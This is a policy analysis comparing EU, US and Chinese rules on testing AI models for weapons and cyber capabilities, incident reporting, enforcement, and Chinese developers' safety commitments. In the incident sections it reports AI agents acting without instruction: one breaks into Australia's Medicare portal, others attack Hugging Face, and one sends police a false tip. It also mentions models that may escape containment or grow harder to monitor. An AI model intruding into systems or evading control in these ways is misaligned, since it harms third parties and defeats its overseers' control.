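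The Chinese rule would cover an attempt to make a biological weapon for the same reason. Its breadth is also a drawback. Some political speech is illegal in China, so a provider that monitors for weapons under this rule must also report users for that speech. The rule applies to services offered to the public, so it would not cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### American guidance on AI incidents in 2026

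On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices on agents that act without instruction. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an action counts as instructed if the instruction came from the operator or "any adversarial source", so the practices do not cover misuse by people.

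For the incidents they cover, the agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. They advise developers to meet any legal reporting duties and then voluntarily share details with CAISSI and an NSA centre. They also ask for reports of near misses, which they define as events that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident.

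NIST may still cover misuse in a second part of its revised incident guide. According to MeriTalk, the agency raised this possibility in its workshop report, Internal Report 8621, but gave no deadline.

In *AI Incident Management*, their slides for the May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) suggest what that part might contain. They separate attacks on AI from incidents in which the use or failure of AI causes harm. Their examples of misuse include a criminal who gets a model's help in creating a bioweapon and a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts. Their working definition requires that the AI system "caused harm", which could leave out a bioweapon that nobody has used yet. The bioweapon example suggests they would want to count such a case, so NIST would need to clarify the definition.

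Sean McGregor, founder of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, argued in slides for NIST that it is a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it is supposed to refuse. Companies could then handle a successful attempt to get around a model's safeguards much as they handle a break-in, using existing procedures. This would work well for requests that a model should always refuse, less well for ordinary programming help that turns out to serve an attack, and hardly at all for open models whose users have removed the safeguards.

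Some practical problems would remain even with better definitions. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants at the NIST workshop pointed out that a model may respond differently to the same input, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. They also discussed contracts that would require vendors to notify their customers of incidents. Investigators need records of prompts and answers, but MeriTalk reports that those records may contain sensitive information that companies must protect.

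### The Medicare intrusion as a test

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No user had told it to, so this was not misuse, but the case is still a useful test of the reporting rules because the portal was a government system and OpenAI took a long time to tell the government.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and informed the Australian government on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga. He writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. He counts more than 80 himself, though his company has a commercial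 interest in the subject.

Developers were often slow to discover these incidents. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Sometimes the victim noticed first. Hugging Face, the model hosting platform, announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

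The Code's reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, including training. Under the Code, the Medicare case would probably have been a serious cybersecurity breach if the agent reached sensitive data or systems. OpenAI would then have had five days to report it after learning in August that its agent was involved, so the report would have been due by 5 September at the latest. OpenAI could argue that a breach in Australia does not concern the EU, since the AI Act governs the European market, although the commitment sets no geographical limit.

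Even a timely report might not have helped Australia, because it would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code's reporting commitment doesn't require a signatory to tell the victim.

Under the Chinese incident measures, the operator of a comparable portal in China would have had one, two or four hours to report the intrusion, depending on who the operator was, if the damage was serious enough. The time would have started only when the operator noticed the intrusion. If the developer noticed it first, as OpenAI apparently did here, the measures would not clearly have required the developer to warn anyone.

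The answers change in some places if a user had ordered the same intrusion.

| Text | The agent acted without instruction | A user ordered the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Report to the AI Office within five days of awareness, if the breach is serious | The same |
| NIST misuse draft | Out of scope | Voluntary report, no deadline |
| October 2026 practices | Voluntary notice to the victim and the government | Out of scope |
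| Chinese incident measures | Victim reports within one to four hours if the incident is serious enough; developer's duty unclear | The same |
| Chinese generative AI measures | No user to report | Provider reports the user's illegal activity, with no fixed deadline |

The Code's deadlines depend on the harm, regardless of who intended it, so a signatory can report before it knows whether a person was behind the attack. An American developer following the voluntary guidance first has to work out whether anyone instructed the agent. If someone did, the October advice to notify the victim does not apply, even though the victim needs the warning just as much.

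## Legal force in the United States, the EU and China

The October practices are voluntary, and the agencies that wrote them cannot punish a developer that keeps an intrusion secret. The European Commission has been able to fine such a developer since August 2026, although the Code that contains the EU's reporting deadlines is also voluntary. Penalties come from the AI Act in the EU, mainly from state law in the United States, and from internet regulation in China, rather than from the guidance itself.

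### From the Code to a fine in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act contains the duties on risk, incidents and security described earlier. It also requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The article does not name weapons. CBRN risks and offensive cyber capabilities appear in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named both when its enforcement powers began.

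The Code supplies detail that can acquire legal weight, as independent testing shows. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, and recital 114 mentions them only "as appropriate". Signatories to the Code commit to using them, with the exceptions described earlier. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts. Her statement goes further than the Act's wording, and a court might not agree with it, but providers now know what the regulator expects.

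The European Commission can fine a company for infringing the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. For signatories, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they keep to the Code, so a case would most likely start with a broken commitment. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that a company that doesn't sign the Code must show that it complies by other means. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's own measures with the Code's. According to the guidelines, non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A non-signatory could, for instance, rely on a large in-house laboratory trial instead of outside evaluators, but it would have to persuade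 the AI Office that the trial was as good.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that in August 2025 some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small companies, to which the safety chapter will matter only if they build a model with systemic risk.

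xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. For weapons-related risks, its position is the same as OpenAI's. Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, which it considered too restrictive. According to TechInformed, the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the September 2026 list doesn't include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

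Chinese developers are still bound by the Act if they put their models on the EU market, because the rules apply wherever a provider is based. Enforcing the rules against them would be harder. A company with no European staff or assets might not pay a fine, and a withdrawal order would have little effect on an open model that people had already downloaded. The developers of some of the strongest downloadable models are therefore outside the Code and among the hardest for the Commission to enforce the Act against.

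Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models marketed before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and Orrick notes that they need not retrain a model if that isn't feasible. The three models that the Code's chairs gave as examples all came out before 2 August 2025.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission usually starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

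An implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how these evaluations work (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Officials studying dangerous capabilities can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including any access the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing, which would let them keep the content of a sensitive biological test from the company.

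In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the law. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

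Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap applies once turnover passes €500 million. The infringement must be intentional or negligent. A provider can also be fined for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers, even if its model turns out to be safe.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. His date is probably more accurate because his firm represents AI providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Separate requests to more than 30 companies covered copyright and summaries of training data.

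The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape. None of the three subjects is specific to weapons, though a company could hardly describe its outside evaluations without mentioning CBRN and cyber tests.

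In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more questions. ECO quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She called a formal investigation a possible next step, so "investigating" in the October report probably meant gathering information.

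By 24 November, the questions also covered changes in the companies' safety practices and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk mentions no fine, and none seems to have followed.

The Act's coverage of these cases is also disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers told journalists that this exemption covers the two companies' tests. But the same provision excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's network is operating in such conditions. The companies could reply that the phrase refers to planned trials with real users.

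The exemption ends when the provider releases the model, so the dispute matters less for the duty to test a model for weapons capability than for a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own staff. Signatories to the Code have accepted that their commitments cover development, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run, but neither text can override the Act.

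The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what companies tell it. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and how much computing power a company used. The new access rules give the Office the legal means to do this, but it still needs people who can judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

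### California's law and the companies' own promises

No federal statute requires American developers to test a model for weapons capability before releasing it. The closest equivalent is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold is ten times the European one.

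Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
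- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition covers help with a biological weapon even if a person directs every step, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts largely alone. The law would therefore probably not cover the customer who spent three weeks adapting malware for use against hospitals. The single-incident rule also excludes the many small frauds that concern NIST.

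California treats public information more strictly than NIST does. California's definition excludes a model's output only if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that similar information is already public. This partly solves the problem of many releases that each add a little risk, because each model is compared with the knowledge available without foundation models.

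SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk and how it protects the model's weights. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or prescribe a test. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework.

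NIST guidance could come to bind an American company through the company's own framework, which must describe how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice. If a developer wrote that it would red-team its models as NIST recommends and then didn't, California could penalise it for breaking that commitment. A more cautious company would commit to less in its framework. A company can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

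In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model treated as High for cyber risk, without some of the safeguards OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Because compliance can depend on a framework's wording, companies are safer making vague commitments, although precise ones would tell the public more.

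Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but not every crime involving a model. The developer in the hospital case might therefore have nothing to report under this law either.

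### New York, Illinois and attempts to override the states

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has taken up the same subject in SB 315.

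A $1 million penalty is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the European maximum for a company with a €20 billion turnover would be several hundred times larger. However, each violation would carry a separate penalty, and a state's lawsuit could force a company to disclose embarrassing documents.

The federal government has tried to stop the states from regulating AI. A proposed ban on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026,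 partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Congress now seems less likely to cancel the states' rules outright, but it could still replace them with national ones.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely told customers it was following the Accord might face a claim for deceptive advertising, but not for breaching the Accord itself.

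### Contracts and negligence

NIST's guidance could also become binding through government contracts, but only for companies that want those contracts. An agency could require a supplier to follow the misuse draft, as agencies have done with some of NIST's cybersecurity guidance. A supplier that broke the contract could lose it, and one that knowingly misstated its compliance to get paid could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

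In a negligence case, a victim could cite the misuse draft as evidence of what a careful developer does. American courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the likelihood of harm multiplied by its size. If a $2 million filter would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, the expected saving is $10 million, and leaving out the filter looks careless. But reasonable estimates of the likelihood of a biological attack can differ by a factor of hundreds, so each side could find an expert whose estimate supported its case.

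The developer would have good defences. The draft is voluntary and unfinished, and a criminal, not the company, chose to carry out the attack. The victim would also have to show that the attack would have failed or done less damage without the model. Both the victim and the company may be unable to establish this uplift for one particular attacker. A developer that had recorded a high uplift in its own tests and released the model anyway would have a much weaker defence. That risk might discourage companies from testing thoroughly unless a law requires the tests.

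### What is binding in China

Chinese developers are not legally required to follow Framework 2.0. The main binding text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in 2023. The Measures forbid output that endangers national security or promotes terrorism or extremism, along with a long list of political and social content. Officials could apply this wording to a chatbot that gives instructions for making a nerve agent, though the Measures don't mention chemical or biological weapons.

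A service must go through filing if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot for the general public easily meets this condition, while a specialised tool for designing proteins might not, even if it were more useful for making a weapon.

The provider sends its self-assessment, test questions, blocked keywords and information about its training data to the provincial office of the CAC, which can test the service before passing the file to the national regulator. The service is usually assessed against GB/T 45654-2025, which replaced TC260-003. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard. Compliance is formally voluntary but close to compulsory in practice, because a provider that ignored the standard would have trouble completing its filing.

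The weapons provisions have hardly made that transition. The question banks test whether models refuse requests, mainly on subjects other than weapons. TC260-003 told providers not to use a source of training data if more than 5% of it was illegal or harmful. That limit makes some sense for political or obscene material, but very little for weapons. A collection of a million documents could pass even if a few dozen of them gave complete instructions for making a pathogen. TC260's advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training remains in the non-binding Framework.

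China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article on AI for the first time. Under the article, the state is to support AI research and strengthen ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not specifically require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

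An older part of the same law is more relevant to cyber misuse. It forbids anyone to provide programs made specifically for breaking into networks, or to give technical support to someone they know is hacking. A general chatbot is probably not such a program, but a developer that discovered a customer was hacking and kept serving the account could be breaking both this rule and the duty to report illegal activity.

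For a Chinese company, losing permission to operate is usually a greater threat than a fine. Authorities can suspend a service if it seriously violates the Interim Measures or its provider refuses to correct a violation. They use their powers often. In June 2025, the CAC reported that the first phase of a national campaign against AI abuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The announced targets included unfiled services and tools that clone faces and voices, but not AI help with weapons. Chinese developers therefore have strong reasons to obey the regulator, but it has given them few enforceable instructions about chemical, biological or cyber capabilities.

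### One duty compared

The table shows who would have to test a model for weapons capability before release and what would happen if they didn't.

| Source | Addressee | Does it require the test? | Maximum penalty | Known enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code as one route | Providers of models with systemic risk | Yes; the Code specifies CBRN and cyber offence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal of the model | Requests for information since August 2026; no known fine |
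| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Indirectly; they must assess catastrophic risk as their own frameworks describe | $1 million per violation | An alleged breach in February 2026; no known penalty |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Indirectly, much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None; in force from January 2027 |
| NIST misuse draft | Mainly initial developers | Recommended only | None | None |
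| Chinese Interim Measures and filing | Providers of public generative AI services | No; filing mainly tests refusals and content | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Frequent action against AI products; none known over weapons testing |
| Framework 2.0 | Developers, operators and users of AI | No binding duty | None | None |

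## Safety commitments and risk frameworks of Chinese developers

Chinese law sets few enforceable rules on weapons-related capabilities, which leaves much to developers' voluntary commitments. Since 2024, several developers have promised more than the regulator requires, and one has helped write guidance on when to publish a model's weights. Such commitments restrict a company most if they state in advance which test results would stop a release.

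### What the companies signed

The first and firmest commitment by a Chinese developer came in May 2024, when the Beijing company Zhipu (now Z.ai) signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic and Google. According to the UK government, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025.

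In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, a domestic text from the AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the text closely resembles the Seoul commitments. In both, companies promise to red-team their models for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety structures.

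CAICT led work on an expanded version, which the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in July 2025. CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions, is the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its creation a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China, but expected it to face substantial challenges at home.

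None of the seven commitments in the expanded version mentions biological or chemical weapons. The sixth comes closest, with companies promising to do more to assess "risks related to the abuse of AI systems in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in high-risk scenarios. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this "a possible nod to preventing catastrophic misuse", and the wording hardly supports a stronger reading. Companies also promise to red-team models before release, but for large models the priorities are general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, health care, finance and law. A separate commitment on infrastructure covers attacks on AI systems rather than attacks that use them.

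The expanded version also lacks the Seoul promise to withhold a model if its risks are too high. Companies set their own "realistic" risk baselines and take "appropriate" measures when they publish weights. A signatory could therefore release any model whose risks it considered acceptable without violating the commitments. Zhipu's Seoul promise is stricter as written, though Seoul signatories also set their own limits on acceptable risk.

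### Red lines, yellow lines and zones

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the much more specific Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they intended as an example for other developers. Its second version, from July 2026, has the same number as TC260's Framework 2.0, so it is called the Shanghai framework here.

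A red line in the Shanghai framework marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model may be approaching one. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents yellow lines as an extension of company policies such as Anthropic's. One of the biological red lines in the framework's 2025 version is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".

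*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and loss of control as the areas in which the second version sets detailed red lines. A footnote adds chemical safety. Neither list includes nuclear weapons or missiles, both of which TC260 names.

To place a model, evaluators first work out how it could lead to harm. They consider the deployment environment (where people use the model and under what controls), the threat source (a malicious user, a careless operator or the model itself) and the enabling capability (what the model can do without added safeguards). They pay most attention to bottleneck abilities, which largely determine whether someone could cause the harm.

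The evaluators then test the model and assign it to a zone for each type of risk:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model with standard precautions.
- In the yellow zone, the developer needs stronger safeguards and specific authorisation.
- In the red zone, the developer restricts or suspends development or release.

A developer can add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable, much as a signatory to the EU Code does.

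Most of the tests produce a score, which is hard to compare with a red line because a red line describes an event in the world. For biology, the 2025 version recommends WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills that biologists use in research. A high score on both is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show that a model would help a novice do laboratory work, because novices' gains on computer tasks have been much larger than their gains in real laboratories.

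### What the evaluations found

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against the first version of its framework in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers seven areas of risk. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed a yellow line for persuasion, but none did for cyber offence.

For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models. They wrote that a firmer answer would require detailed threat modelling and deeper tests. The zones therefore gave clear results for hacking and persuasion but not for biological and chemical weapons, where wrongly rating a model green could do the most damage.

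A February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026), reduced the seven areas to five and left out biology and chemistry. It introduced more complex scenarios for cyber offence.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks the risks of leading models. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest score on its risk index rose in one year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 17% for chemical risks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low scores throughout. The scores of models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba (the Qwen series) rose early and then fell.

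GPT and Claude models are among the most capable in the world, so safeguards evidently improve a model's score on the index, which also counts dangerous abilities. That is reasonable for models that people can use only through the developer's service, but it probably makes open-weight models look safer than they are, because users can remove their safeguards.

The trend is harder to judge for 2026. In May, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so different tests may explain part of the increase. Even so, the July 2025 finding that no model crossed a yellow line for cyber offence is no longer a good guide to current models.

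### A framework for publishing weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their open-weight framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, which published it in November 2026. It addresses a weakness in the Shanghai framework, whose main precautions for the yellow zone are checking users' identities, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people deploy the model. These precautions all depend on the developer controlling access, so they stop working once the weights are public.

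Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. They want developers to assess what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into, rather than how it behaves at release. This requires retraining the model for harmful purposes, editing its weights, and giving auditors full access. Such testing is far more demanding than measuring refusal rates, as China's filing procedure does, and resembles the test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

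The open-weight framework distinguishes four groups of potential attackers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks for getting around safeguards. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can retrain it more thoroughly and build agents around the model. The best-equipped actors have resources comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues stress that one group can help another, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards once and upload the result for everyone else.

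The framework also adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which includes cyber defences and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three exceeds what society can absorb. This reasoning is sound, since the same hacking tool does less damage where people patch their software quickly. But the framework gives no units for comparing danger with resilience, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It also refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", although people in every country can download a published model. A model that a large Chinese bank can defend against may overwhelm a small hospital abroad.

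Another recommendation could leave dangerous models with too little testing. It calls for the most intensive evaluation of open models that exceed the best closed ones, and a simplified evaluation of those well below them. Because the best closed models keep improving, a new open model could be well below them and still be better at hacking than a model that worried its developer a few months earlier. Tse and colleagues partly address this by warning that small increases in risk add up over many releases, and by asking developers to review the threshold periodically.

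Z.ai is the first named company in this comparison to help write a framework for its own type of release. The framework makes recommendations to developers in general, and Z.ai does not promise in it to apply them to its next model.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had already tried a staged release a few months earlier. On 14 August 2026, it launched GLM-5.3 through its own service and, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the company's own test results:

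| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |

Both models share the same base model. Z.ai got the improvement from further training and said hacking ability had grown faster than it expected. A company that checks its threshold only when it trains a new base model would have missed this change.

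During the delay, vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai also limited the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia is not a neutral source, because it later wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai and used GLM-5.3 in it as an example of good practice. However, Wagner's claim is easy to check, and nobody seems to have contradicted it.

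Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, as it had said it would. The delay gave defenders some time. Z.ai and Chinese security teams had used the company's cyber systems to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and Z.ai was notifying those projects. Only 53 of these vulnerabilities (about 2%) were public when it announced the model, and two weeks is a short time to patch the rest.

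*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's restrictions no longer bind anyone who runs a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own machines. The licence does require some large hosting companies to pass a security review by Z.ai, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). This requirement may stop a careless business from offering the model without safeguards, but criminals will ignore it.

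Before the safety evaluation was complete, Z.ai also announced how long it expected the delay to last. The company could have extended the delay after a bad result. But neither Z.ai's reported statements nor the account by Tse and colleagues specifies what result would have kept the weights private or which zone the model was in.

### What other developers disclose

Moonshot AI went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro by publishing cyber scores both with and without its training restrictions, so outsiders can see roughly how much ability the restrictions removed. DeepSeek disclosed risks by submitting its R1 paper to peer review at *Nature*, which published it in 2025. Tse and colleagues cite that paper for the point that better reasoning makes misuse more feasible if users can still get around a model's safeguards, and that retraining can weaken those safeguards further.

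None of these is a policy that states in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 developers that had published one by late 2025. The list includes companies from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi are absent, as is Zhipu, which had promised such a framework in Seoul. By comparison, Anthropic's June 2026 system card stated which chemical and biological threshold its model had not crossed and described what the model could do without safeguards.

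Z.ai has become more open since Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, noted in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 that the company had shared more about how it assesses risk. The institute's reviewers still found that companies' disclosures fell short. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the fuller frameworks of five American developers also sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

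### Preparation for binding rules or a signal of alignment

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether CnAISDA shows a serious national commitment or is "mostly talk". The same question applies to Chinese developers. They may be preparing for standards the state will later make binding, or showing foreign partners and their own government that they share the right concerns, without changing what they release.

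China's usual way of making rules supports the first reading. Geopolitechs described version 1.0 of TC260's Framework as a "toolbox" that was useful mainly as preparation for more detailed rules. TC260's question-bank tests also began as a technical document and became a national standard within two years. CAICT could help turn the commitments into national standards too, because it works on standards and safety evaluations as well as the commitments.

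Official interest in weapons-related risks grew in 2026. Concordia's newsletter reported in September that China's AI regulator had warned about combining AI with biology, and in October that experts had drafted AI laws. TC260 issued version 3.0 of its Framework on 14 September. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee wants developers and open-source communities to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security.

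Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent also contributed to a proposal for stricter practice, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). For risks with widespread and irreversible consequences, it recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. It also calls for ways to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any contributor's employer, so it does not commit Alibaba or the other companies to these measures.

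None of this shows that a binding test for weapons capability is coming. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing. She said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

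The second reading fits the commitments of 2024 and 2025 better. Their wording closely follows the Seoul text but omits its strongest promise. Signatories set their own baselines, and no Chinese developer had joined METR's list by late 2025. A company could have signed both Chinese versions without changing which models it released or when.

It fits the cyber releases of 2026 less well. Z.ai delayed releasing its weights and Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability, although both had commercial reasons not to. These decisions changed what people could download and when, but the commitments may not have caused them. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI had already shown how much damage capable models could do, and a Chinese company whose model was used in a serious attack would have had to answer to its own government.

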